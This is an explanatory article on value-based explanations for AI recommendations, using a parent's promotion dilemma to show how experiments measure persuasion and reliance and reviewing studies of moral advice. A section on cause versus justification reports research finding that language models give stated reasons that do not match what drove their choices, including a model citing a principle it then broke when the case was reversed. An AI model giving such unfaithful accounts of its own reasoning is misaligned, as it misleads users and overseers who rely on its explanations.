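# Value-based explanations and the persuasiveness of AI recommendations

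## What is a value-based explanation?

A value-based explanation supports a recommendation by appealing to something people care about in many parts of life, such as looking after others, doing well or staying safe. AI systems now advise people on jobs, money and family matters, and they can give such explanations for almost any option. Researchers have begun to ask whether these explanations make people more likely to follow the advice.

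For example, a parent might ask a chatbot whether to accept a promotion with longer hours or keep that time for their children. Two values conflict in this choice: benevolence, which is care for the people one is close to, and achievement, which is personal success through showing competence. The four replies below pair each recommendation with each value, as in a study reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026).

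| | Benevolence | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn it down** | "Turn it down. Your children need you at home in the evenings, and being there is how you look after them." | "Turn it down. You will be free when a more senior post opens, and that is the one that will make your name." |
| **Take it** | "Take it. The higher salary will give your children security and choices for years." | "Take it. The post will show what you can do and put you in line to run the department." |

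Each column uses one value to support opposite advice, and each row uses different values to support the same advice. A parent therefore cannot predict a chatbot's recommendation just from knowing that it puts family first, or identify the value behind a recommendation just from agreeing with it. The four replies are not equally believable, because turning down a promotion for the sake of one's career makes sense only if a better offer is coming. An experimenter who compares the replies has to account for this difference.

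### Values and how psychologists measure them

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. They are beliefs tied to emotion, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Values are broader than attitudes. Disliking overtime is an attitude towards one thing, while caring about one's family affects decisions about where to live, whom to vote for and how to spend a Sunday. A value's rank matters as much as its breadth, since each person holds many values and puts some above others.

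Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, arranged in a circle so that neighbours share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two oppositions organise the circle. The first sets self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature) against self-enhancement (achievement and power). The second sets openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, shares elements of openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. Seeking success is likely to get in the way of helping others, but it does not have to, and the reply that recommends the promotion for the children's sake relies on this.

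A small laboratory game shows why the order of a person's values matters. Ninety participants in Israel each chose how to divide money with an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative choice gave the other person the most but required the participant to give up a little. Cooperation correlated with benevolence scores at 0.38 and with power scores at −0.37. Among people high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups, including people high on both values. An explanation that appeals to benevolence may likewise fail to persuade someone who also values power. Nearly everyone endorses benevolence to some degree, so it is more useful to know what a given person ranks above it. Even then, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in behaviour, so predicting which option someone will favour from their value scores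 is a rough guess.

To obtain such scores, many studies use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures values indirectly. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to do things in an original way or someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. A value's score is the average rating of its portraits. The original questionnaire has 40 portraits. Park and colleagues, like the European Social Survey, use a version with 21, or about two per value.

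Studies of the survey's data, collected with the short 21-portrait form, could separate only seven of the ten values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. Longer questionnaires can separate more values. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recovered 19 narrower values from the answers of 9,590 people. With the short form, a contrast between values on opposite sides of the circle, such as benevolence and achievement, is more reliable than one between benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours.

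Schwartz's theory also suggests why a value-based explanation might persuade people. A value affects behaviour only when something activates it, and Schwartz cites experiments in which bringing values to mind changed what people did. Even value-related words in a puzzle can make a value come to mind more easily. If that is right, a sentence about one's children could be somewhat persuasive merely because it mentions caring for them, and it should be most persuasive to people who already rank that value high.

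### Neighbouring kinds of explanation

A recommendation identifies one option as the one to take, and an explanation adds something meant to help the user make sense of that recommendation. What counts as an explanation depends on the field. Tintarev and Masthoff use a broad definition in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, where "It is a funny comedy" can explain a film recommendation even if the software picked the film because similar users liked it. Research on AI models mostly uses a narrower definition, which *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) summarises as information about what influences the model's decision. Value-based explanations easily fit the broad definition but only sometimes fit the narrow one.

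The most common explanations in the narrow sense cite features, which are items of input data. For example, a lender's system might report that the applicant's income was low. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. In the counterfactual version, the explanation is that the same applicant would have got the loan at 50 or younger. Neither explanation gives a standard by which refusing the loan is a good thing to do. The explanation becomes value-based if it adds that the refusal protects the applicant from a debt they could not repay.

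An explanation that describes consequences is closer to a value-based one. If the parent is told "The job pays a fifth more and adds ten hours a week", they can see why this matters without being told which values are involved. Value-based explanations usually combine facts or forecasts like these with a statement of the values they serve. A value-based explanation can therefore persuade through its facts alone, so comparing it with a recommendation that has no explanation can't show whether the facts or the appeal to values made the difference.

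Value disclosure tells users about an AI's values without arguing for any option, as when a chatbot's description lists honesty and care for others as its priorities. It also differs from showing users how an AI system represents their own values. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a tool that does this by displaying topic graphs and reasoning logs for people to examine.

"Valuings" are easily confused with "values". The term comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain their own behaviour, and covers expressions of liking or disliking for an action or its outcome. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, builds valuings into belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Its example is Jo, a visiting academic who wants coffee. The kitchen has bad free coffee, a colleague's office has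 good free coffee if she is in, and a shop sells very good coffee. To explain a choice, the algorithm goes back through the tree of plans and collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and a preference for the chosen option over each one that was open but not taken. If the colleague is away and Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is that Jo had money, the colleague was not in her office, and Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

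In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) writes the last element as *N*₁ < *N*₂, where *N*₂ is the preferred option. This ranks two concrete options in one situation. A value such as benevolence or security is much broader than a preference for shop coffee, and it explains many such rankings. The two ideas have a common root, since Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, designed the underlying kind of agent to explain decisions by the moral values involved and to take account of the user's priorities.

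In two surveys that Winikoff and colleagues describe, people preferred explanations that contained valuings. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of a coffee choice, and the top two both contained valuings. The vague explanation "This is the best possible coffee available" came last in two of the three groups. The second survey concerned a phone assistant that had bought its user a bus ticket without asking. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that including a valuing multiplied the odds of people preferring an explanation by about eleven, while including a belief multiplied them by a little over two.

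Those participants compared texts side by side and did not have to decide whether to take the bus. Winikoff later gave separate groups a full explanation, a shorter one or none (104 people in all), and neither explanation raised trust significantly. In two of six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. This is evidence against assuming that an explanation people prefer will also persuade them, but it is not evidence against valuings in particular, because the explanations mixed them with beliefs and goals.

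### Cause and justification

The program builds Jo's explanation from the conditions and preferences that produced the choice, so the explanation reports a cause. Chatbots' explanations usually aren't built this way. A justification gives reasons in favour of a result, and these can be good reasons even if they played no part in producing it. This distinction is old in philosophy. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) gives the example of asking why it is right to donate to Doctors Without Borders, which is a different question from why a particular person donated.

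"Because it gives you time with your children" can be read as a causal report or as a justification. As a causal report, it means that the system recommended turning down the promotion because of that value. As a justification, it means that the value makes turning down the promotion a good choice. In Park and colleagues' study, a language model wrote all four kinds of reply for every dilemma, so the stated value cannot have decided the recommendation. The replies are still value-based explanations, because the term describes what a reason appeals to, regardless of how the recommendation was produced.

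Researchers disagree about which of the two a user needs. Górski argues that a borrower who has been refused a loan gets little from weights and formulas, and needs reasons that connect the decision to legal and social norms. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) argue in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that an explanation must match the system's actual reasoning, because an invented one can mislead and be worse than none. The answer depends largely on what the user wants to do with the reason. The parent can judge unaided whether evenings at home are worth more than a salary, but if that value did not produce the chatbot's advice, the parent cannot use it to predict what the chatbot will advise next.

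The reasons a language model gives for an output may not be what caused it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that these models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) also raises the problem that values depend on one another, so an explanation can attribute a decision to the wrong one. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models justified their choices in moral dilemmas with principles from a higher stage of moral development than the choices reflected.

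Some of the evidence is positive. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, with other models as the observers. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors, so they carry information about how the models decide. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car that could not stop should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it went against that principle and swerved into the men.

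A more direct test is to remove the reason and see whether the decision changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on small open models that had rejected an option, giving a fact missing from its profile as the reason. In one design, adding the missing fact changed the models' choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The same comparison was not statistically significant in two other designs. The method would also apply to values. If a chatbot advises against the promotion for the children's sake, one could tell it that the children have grown up and left home, and ask again.

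An explanation can give a true cause and still leave out others. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) gives the example of Bella, who wears no mask at the office because the surroundings are safe and because masks give her eczema. She mentions only the safe surroundings to Alice, who cares about health. The paper's software agents choose reasons in the same way, leaving out private facts that bear on neither party's values. The tests were simulations in which an observing agent accepts a reason if its own rules would have led to the same action, so they provide little evidence about whether people would accept it.

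### What an explanation is for

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation can serve.

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Win users over to trying or buying the item |
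| Efficiency | Cut the time that a decision takes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

A persuasive explanation is also effective when the advice is good, but not when it is bad. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations between two options, 80 of them good, and users follow 60% of both the good and the bad ones. An explanation that raises both rates to 70% adds eight good decisions and two bad ones. Users do better overall, but only because most of the recommendations are good; they are no better at spotting the bad ones. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations were good, the same explanation would add two good decisions and eight bad ones.

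Tintarev and Masthoff measure effectiveness by having people rate an item after reading the explanation, try the item, and rate it again. A large gap between the ratings means the explanation gave a false impression, for example by overselling a dull film. In their studies of films and cameras, tailoring explanations to each user's tastes unexpectedly made the explanations less effective, though it may have made users more satisfied. Value-based explanations may have the same problem, since they are also easy to tailor to the user.

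An explanation about the promotion is harder to evaluate. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's worth by how much it changes the accuracy of people's decisions, which requires a correct answer. The parent has no correct answer to check against and cannot try both options and compare them. Experiments on value-laden advice tend to measure persuasion partly because researchers can count how many people an explanation persuades far more easily than how many it helps.

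Persuasion is a change that a message causes in what someone believes or chooses. Trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, here the AI system. Reliance is acting on the system's advice. The parent might find the case for the promotion convincing and still distrust the chatbot, or might follow its advice out of tiredness without having changed their mind.

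## How do studies measure whether an explanation persuaded anyone?

Persuasion is a change, so measuring it requires a comparison. If a parent turns down a promotion after reading a chatbot's advice, the advice may have changed their mind, or they may have already planned to turn it down. Asking for their decision before showing the advice helps distinguish these possibilities. But a recommendation can change minds even without an explanation, so to isolate the explanation's effect, researchers compare people who get a recommendation with a reason to people who get the same recommendation without one.

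### A first answer, then advice

In the standard procedure, a person answers a question alone, sees advice, and answers again. The procedure comes from research on human advice, which calls the person who decides the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Each correct answer earned a small bonus. The AI's accuracy was 86% in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which let them see how people respond to bad advice.

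*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) adds a check between the two answers. Participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, so the researchers knew they had looked at the advice. This is a sensible precaution in any study of explanations, since even a good explanation will seem unpersuasive if nobody reads it.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. Without that first answer, it is hard to tell whether the AI influenced a final answer that matches its own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even with a first answer, researchers can't measure reliance in people who agreed with the AI from the start, because they would probably have given the same final answer without it.

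Some researchers show advice only to people who disagree with it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used this design after a trial with ten students in which nobody abandoned an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but participants soon learn that any advice they see will contradict them. It is also riskier with value-based explanations than with plain verdicts, because it cannot detect when an explanation makes people reconsider a decision that the advice supports. For example, a parent who has decided to turn down a promotion for their children's sake might read that turning it down is the way to a more senior post, find this reason distasteful, and reconsider.

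Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice can change how they respond to it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read images with the help of an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, perhaps because people anchor on what they have already said. The effect could be stronger on personal questions, since a parent who has just said that family comes first would have to reverse that position to accept contrary advice, but the study did not test this.

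Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give anchoring as one reason to prefer one-shot designs, in which people see the question and the advice together and answer only once. Their other reason is that these designs are more realistic, because many people who use AI at work never make a separate decision first. This is surely also true of many people who ask a chatbot what to do.

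A one-shot design needs another way to find out what people would have chosen unaided, and the usual one is a separate group that gets no advice. Suppose 60% of that group choose the option that the AI recommends to everyone else, and 72% of the advised group choose it. If the groups are alike and the advice drove nobody away, then 12 of the 40 people in every hundred who would have disagreed must have switched, which is 30%. In general,

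agreement rate = unaided agreement + (1 − unaided agreement) × switch rate.

This gives a figure for the group as a whole. It cannot identify the individuals who changed their minds, as a first answer can.

### Counting changed decisions

Most of the measures are simple fractions or differences. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the agreement and switch rates in the form below, as the "agreement fraction" and "switch fraction".

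| Measure | Formula | First answer needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's recommendation / all final decisions | No |
| Switch rate | Decisions changed to the AI's recommendation / decisions that first differed from it | Yes |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | Yes |
| Choice share | People who choose an option / all people in the group | No |
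| Advice effect | Choice share when advised for the option − choice share when advised against it | No |
| Effect on a rating | Mean rating with the explanation − mean rating without it | No |

The same result can look small when measured by the agreement rate and large when measured by the switch rate. In a hypothetical study, two groups of 100 people receive an AI recommendation, one with an explanation and one without. In each group, 60 people agree with the AI from the start and keep their answer, and 40 disagree. Of those 40, 12 switch without an explanation and 20 switch with one. The explanation raises the agreement rate from 72% to 80% and the switch rate from 30% to 50%.

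The agreement rate rises from 72% to 80%, a gain of 8 points. The switch rate, which counts only people who disagreed at first, rises from 30% (12 of 40) to 50% (20 of 40), a gain of 20 points. Both gains describe the same eight extra people. A reader who sees only the 20-point gain may think the explanation moved a fifth of all users, rather than a fifth of those who had disagreed. The gap between the two gains widens as more people agree at first, so two studies with equally persuasive explanations can report very different gains in agreement.

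The switch rate is also incomplete, because it leaves out the 60 people who agreed at first. If the explanation led three of them to disagree, agreement would rise by only 5 points, but the switch rate would still rise by 20.

Weight of advice applies when the answer is a number. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for instance, participants made a forecast, saw recommendations from one or more advisers, and then revised their forecast. Suppose the parent is willing to work 40 hours a week, a chatbot suggests 50, and the parent settles on 44. The weight of advice is (44 − 40) / (50 − 40), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A negative weight means they moved away from it.

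The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero, and it can give misleading values when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 49 hours, is advised to work 50 and ends at 52 has a weight of 3, but this doesn't mean the advice persuaded them three times as much as someone who ended at 50.

For dilemmas, the plain difference between a person's ratings before and after reading an explanation is easier to defend than weight of advice. A researcher could ask the parent to mark a scale from 0 (certain to turn the job down) to 100 (certain to take it). A parent who moves from 20 to 40 after reading a case for the promotion has changed their mind somewhat but would still turn it down, so neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate would show the change. Weight of advice would also require a number for the chatbot's advice. "Take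 it" is not a point on the scale, and treating it as 100 assumes that the chatbot recommended complete certainty.

### When the AI can be wrong

None of these measures distinguishes good advice from bad. Suppose the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that of the 40 cases where people first disagreed with the AI, the AI was right in 20 and the person was right in the other 20.

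| Among the 40 who first disagreed | Bare recommendation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person switches (now correct) | 8 | 11 |
| AI right, person stays (still wrong) | 12 | 9 |
| AI wrong, person switches (now wrong) | 4 | 9 |
| AI wrong, person stays (still correct) | 16 | 11 |
| **Correct final answers** | **24** | **22** |

The explanation persuaded eight more people to switch, but the group ended up with two fewer correct answers because three of those switches corrected a mistake and five introduced one. With no advice, 20 of the 40 would have been correct, so the recommendation added four correct answers on its own and only two with the explanation.

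Schemmer and colleagues devised a pair of measures that separate the two kinds of switch:

- **Relative AI reliance** = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

In the example, relative AI reliance rises from 40% to 55%, and relative self-reliance falls from 80% to 55%. Readers need both figures because their combined effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right in 30 of the 40 cases and people had switched at the same rates, the explanation would have raised correct answers from 20 to 22.

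When Schemmer and colleagues applied the measures to their hotel reviews, the highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. They concluded that the explanations had not simply made people follow the AI more often, since that would have reduced self-reliance too. The data are too imprecise to confirm this. With about 100 people in each group, the results are also consistent with a true fall in self-reliance of up to ten points, which would be as large as the gain in AI reliance.

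Other experiments are closer to the worked example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were based on features alone. People who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1 and 25 points. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on loan applications in a one-shot design. One group saw the profit or loss that the system predicted for each choice. That group tended to follow the AI more than people who saw no explanation or a list of important features, and the increase was greatest where the AI was wrong. This was a pilot study, but it is more relevant to value-based explanations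 than the hotel reviews are, because predicted outcomes show people what they stand to gain or lose.

An overall score can hide such a pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0% of the time) and with them (37.7%). There was no sign that explanations affected people's willingness to follow correct advice and wrong advice differently, so the gain is not evidence that anyone became better at telling the two apart.

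Schoeffer and colleagues show that an agreement rate implies little about accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in seven of ten decisions and a person follows it in seven. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations, they get everything right. If they follow all three wrong recommendations and only four correct ones, their accuracy is 40%. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would average 58%, which is worse than the 70% they would get by following the AI every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow an AI from how well they tell its good advice from bad.

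Published overreliance figures need particular care because researchers divide by different totals. In the worked example, nine people with an explanation gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. That is 45% of the 20 who faced wrong advice, but 22.5% of the 40 who disagreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis give the formula with the larger total. Jakubik and colleagues had no first answers, so they counted everyone who followed a wrong recommendation, including people who would have made the same mistake alone.

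### When no answer is correct

The parent's decision has no correct answer to score against, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not apply. Agreement and switch rates still do, because neither requires a correct answer. One-shot studies can also measure the advice effect by giving some people advice for an option and others advice against it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used this design for a question about sacrificing one life to save five.

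Suppose 65% of people say they would take the promotion after a bare recommendation to take it, and 45% after a bare recommendation to turn it down. The advice effect is 20 points. Suppose that with explanations the shares are 72% and 42%, so the effect is 30 points. Then

explanation's contribution = advice effect with explanation − advice effect without it = 30 − 20 = 10 points.

The explanation accounts for only 10 of the 30 points, since the bare recommendation accounts for the other 20. Testing advice in only one direction can also mislead. If both explanations appealed to achievement, one to recommend the promotion and the other to recommend waiting for something better, reading about success might make the promotion more attractive to everybody. The share choosing it could then be 72% among people advised to take it and 52% among those advised to wait. An experimenter who tested only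 the advice to take the job would see a rise from 65% to 72% and call the explanation persuasive. But the advice effect would still be 20 points, so the explanation would have added nothing to the recommendation's influence. It would still have moved both groups towards the promotion, and a careful report would give all four shares so that readers can see this.

The advice effect and the agreement rate are closely related. When equal numbers of people get advice in each direction,

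advice effect = 2 × agreement rate − 1.

In the first set of figures, agreement is 60% with the bare recommendation (65% of one half and 55% of the other) and 65% with the explained one. This 5-point gain in agreement is the same result as a 10-point gain in the advice effect. Studies can therefore appear to disagree by a factor of two only because they use different measures.

An advice effect does not show how much of the difference came from advice to take an option and how much from advice against it. If 64% of people would take the promotion with no advice, the bare advice to take it had almost no effect, and nearly all of the difference came from the advice against it. Separating the two requires a group that receives no advice. The explanation's contribution is also harder to estimate than the advice effect, because it combines four shares, each with its own sampling error.

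### Ratings of the advice

Many researchers also ask people whether the advice makes sense (plausibility), how strong a case it makes (convincingness), how much they trust the system that gave it, and whether they would follow it (intention). Schemmer and colleagues, for example, measured trust by having participants rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale.

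To compare people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the recommendation, researchers need a question that both groups can answer, such as how convincing they found the recommendation. They can't ask both groups how convincing the explanation was, because one group never saw one.

Explanations often change people's ratings without changing their behaviour, or the reverse. In the hotel experiment, explanations led people to accept more correct advice, but average trust hardly changed (4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them). In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, arguments made moral advice seem more plausible but had no detectable effect on people's judgments. Even people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI only weakly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings correlated at 0.425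 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

Part of the reason is that the questions measure trust in a system, which builds up over time, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, whereas each decision concerns a single recommendation. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, add that researchers should decide whether they mean trust in one decision, one system or AI generally, and that trust can change during an experiment. A single question at the end, after some good advice and some bad, would not separate these kinds of trust or show how trust had changed.

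A choice between two options also shows a change in opinion only when the change is large enough to alter the decision. An explanation can make the promotion look considerably better to a parent who still turns it down, or thoroughly convince a parent who was going to take it anyway. In both cases the ratings would rise and the decisions would stay the same.

The order of the questions matters as well. People who rate advice after choosing may be justifying their choice, so a high rating could be a result of following the advice rather than a cause. Asking for the rating first avoids this, but it makes people evaluate advice they might otherwise have skimmed.

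Behaviour is the better evidence of whether explanations make people follow recommendations. But in studies of dilemmas, the behaviour measured is often a hypothetical choice. Participants who say they would turn down the promotion are not actually being offered one, so their final choice is closer to a statement of intention. The people judging hotel reviews could at least lose money by following bad advice.

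### What a final answer leaves out

Most of these measures come from studies in which an AI supplies a label, such as "fake", and a person accepts or rejects it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how this set-up lets researchers treat reliance as yes or no. Advice from a chatbot rarely fits a yes-or-no choice. The parent might accept the chatbot's reasoning about the children but reject its conclusion, and so take the promotion and ask for shorter hours. Measured by agreement rate, this would count as a failure to persuade. To detect such partial influence, researchers would have to offer more than two options or ask people to explain their decisions, and then judge which parts of the advice influenced them.

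The final answer also comes very soon after the advice, often within a minute or two. Raees and Papangelis found that research on appropriate reliance mostly measures single interactions and seldom follows people over time. Experiments with many rounds can show whether people come to rely on an adviser more or less as they use it. The forecasting task in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, for example, had 32 main rounds. But each round posed a new problem, so the results do not show whether someone who changed their mind in round 3 still held the new view later.

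To find out whether a change of mind lasts, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question again after a delay, without showing the advice. In the example of 100 people per group, 12 switched after a bare recommendation and 20 after an explanation. If nine of the 12 and ten of the 20 still held their new view a week later, the explanation's advantage would have shrunk from eight people to one. Some participants would not return for the second survey, and they might differ from those who did. The delay would still make the study more like real life, where a parent usually has days to think about a job offer and can talk it over with other people before answering.

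## Does a moral reason make AI advice more influential than the advice alone?

Krügel and colleagues found that adding a moral reason did not make AI advice more influential, but Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that it did. Both teams gave people moral dilemmas with an AI's answer, and gave only some participants a reason for that answer. The reasons were ethical arguments or principles, such as minimising harm. They closely resemble value-based explanations because they present the recommended option as serving something people care about.

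### One dilemma and 1,269 people

Krügel and colleagues collected their data in May 2023. Participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, and judged whether pushing was right. Before judging, they read advice in one of eight versions. It favoured pushing or opposed it, it came with an ethical argument or without one, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. These are the shares who approved of pushing when the advice came from ChatGPT:

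| | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Advised to push | 70% | 77% |
| Advised not to push | 27% | 23% |
| **Advice effect** | **43 points** | **54 points** |

The advice effect was large in both columns, but it was 11 points smaller when the advice included an argument.

How much of that difference could be chance? Among people who saw ChatGPT's advice, 332 read an argument and 315 did not, while 346 read advice to push and 301 read advice against it. If the arguments were spread evenly over the two directions, the four groups had about 178, 154, 168 and 147 members. The standard error of the difference between the two advice effects is then

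√(0.70 × 0.30/178 + 0.27 × 0.73/154 + 0.77 × 0.23/168 + 0.23 × 0.77/147) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 points. A 95% interval extends about 13.5 points on either side of the estimate, so it runs from −24 to +2 points. Zero is inside it, which means the experiment does not show that arguments weaken advice. But the interval leaves almost no room for a benefit. An argument could have added about 2 points to the advice effect at most, which is the same as 1 point on the agreement rate. The published percentages are rounded, and in the worst case this would raise the limits to about 4 points and 2 points. A contribution of 10 points, like the one in the earlier promotion example, is well outside the range.

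This is a tight limit for a study of persuasion, though it applies only to one famous dilemma and the arguments these participants read. Arguments made no more difference when the advice came from a moral advisor, so distrust of chatbots does not explain the result. Participants did, however, rate advice as more plausible when it included an argument.

The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice to push, the advice against pushing, or both changed people's judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about the same dilemma before showing them any advice, and 27% approved of pushing. If about as many participants in the ChatGPT experiment would have approved without advice, then advice against pushing barely changed approval, and a bare recommendation to push raised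 it from roughly 27% to 77%. The comparison is loose because the Japanese sample consisted of students and people over 65, but it suggests that a recommendation without a reason persuaded many people to endorse an act that most people reject.

### Eighteen dilemmas and a scripted voice

Venerina and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which confederates posing as participants all give the same wrong answer and the real participant decides whether to go along with it. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups. A control group answered 18 dilemmas alone. Another group answered on a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same scripted answers aloud before or after the participant. The other two groups heard the answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI, but a confederate was playing recordings of a synthetic voice on cue.

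All the dilemmas resembled the trolley problem. In one, a visitor to an aquarium has broken his neck and is lying on the hose that supplies oxygen to five others, and moving him would kill him. The script gave an answer that the researchers expected most participants to reject on 12 of the 18 dilemmas, and a conventional answer on the other six. One AI group (41 people) heard only the answers, while the other (42 people) also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives."

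The researchers scored conformity by how far a participant's answers were from a set of reference answers, so lower scores mean more conformity. The average score was 1.56 with the AI's answers alone, 1.23 with the AI's answers and reasons, and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups is 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. With groups of about 40, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.25, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

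The claim that a reasoning AI matched a human majority has weaker support, because finding no difference between groups of this size does not show that they are the same. The two averages differ by 0.11 with a standard error of 0.15, so a human majority could be about 0.4 points more influential, which would be a larger gap than the one between the two AI groups.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear what the score measures. The paper describes the reference answers as derived from the control group, which answered without any influence. If so, a low score would mean that people answered much as they would have alone, which would reverse the finding. The researchers presumably measured distance from the scripted answers, which they had designed to oppose the control group's. That reading fits their interviews, in which people who had heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI, while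 those who had also heard reasons described it as a guide. A score for the control group would have shown which reading is correct, but the paper does not report one.

It is also unclear which kind of answer the AI's script favoured. In the description of the method, the AI gives deontological answers, which follow rules such as not killing, but according to the discussion, its reasons moved people towards utilitarian answers, which favour saving the larger number. The quoted example about preserving more lives fits the discussion. Even if the two AI groups did answer differently, the direction of the AI's influence remains uncertain.

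The experiment included a good check on whether people meant what they said. Each participant answered aloud and then filled in a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, so many people agreed with the majority in public but disagreed on paper. The figure was 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons and 0.8% in the group that heard only its answers. People who went along with the reasoning AI therefore seem to have meant it, at least shortly after hearing the recording. If the human group's score of 1.12 comes from spoken answers, it overstates how far the majority changed people's minds.

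### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) comes closest to resolving the mixed evidence. It used ordinary dilemmas, such as whether someone who has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 should break the promise on learning that it would fetch $300 online. In the paper's third study, participants interacted with a language model that supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive than giving no reasons.

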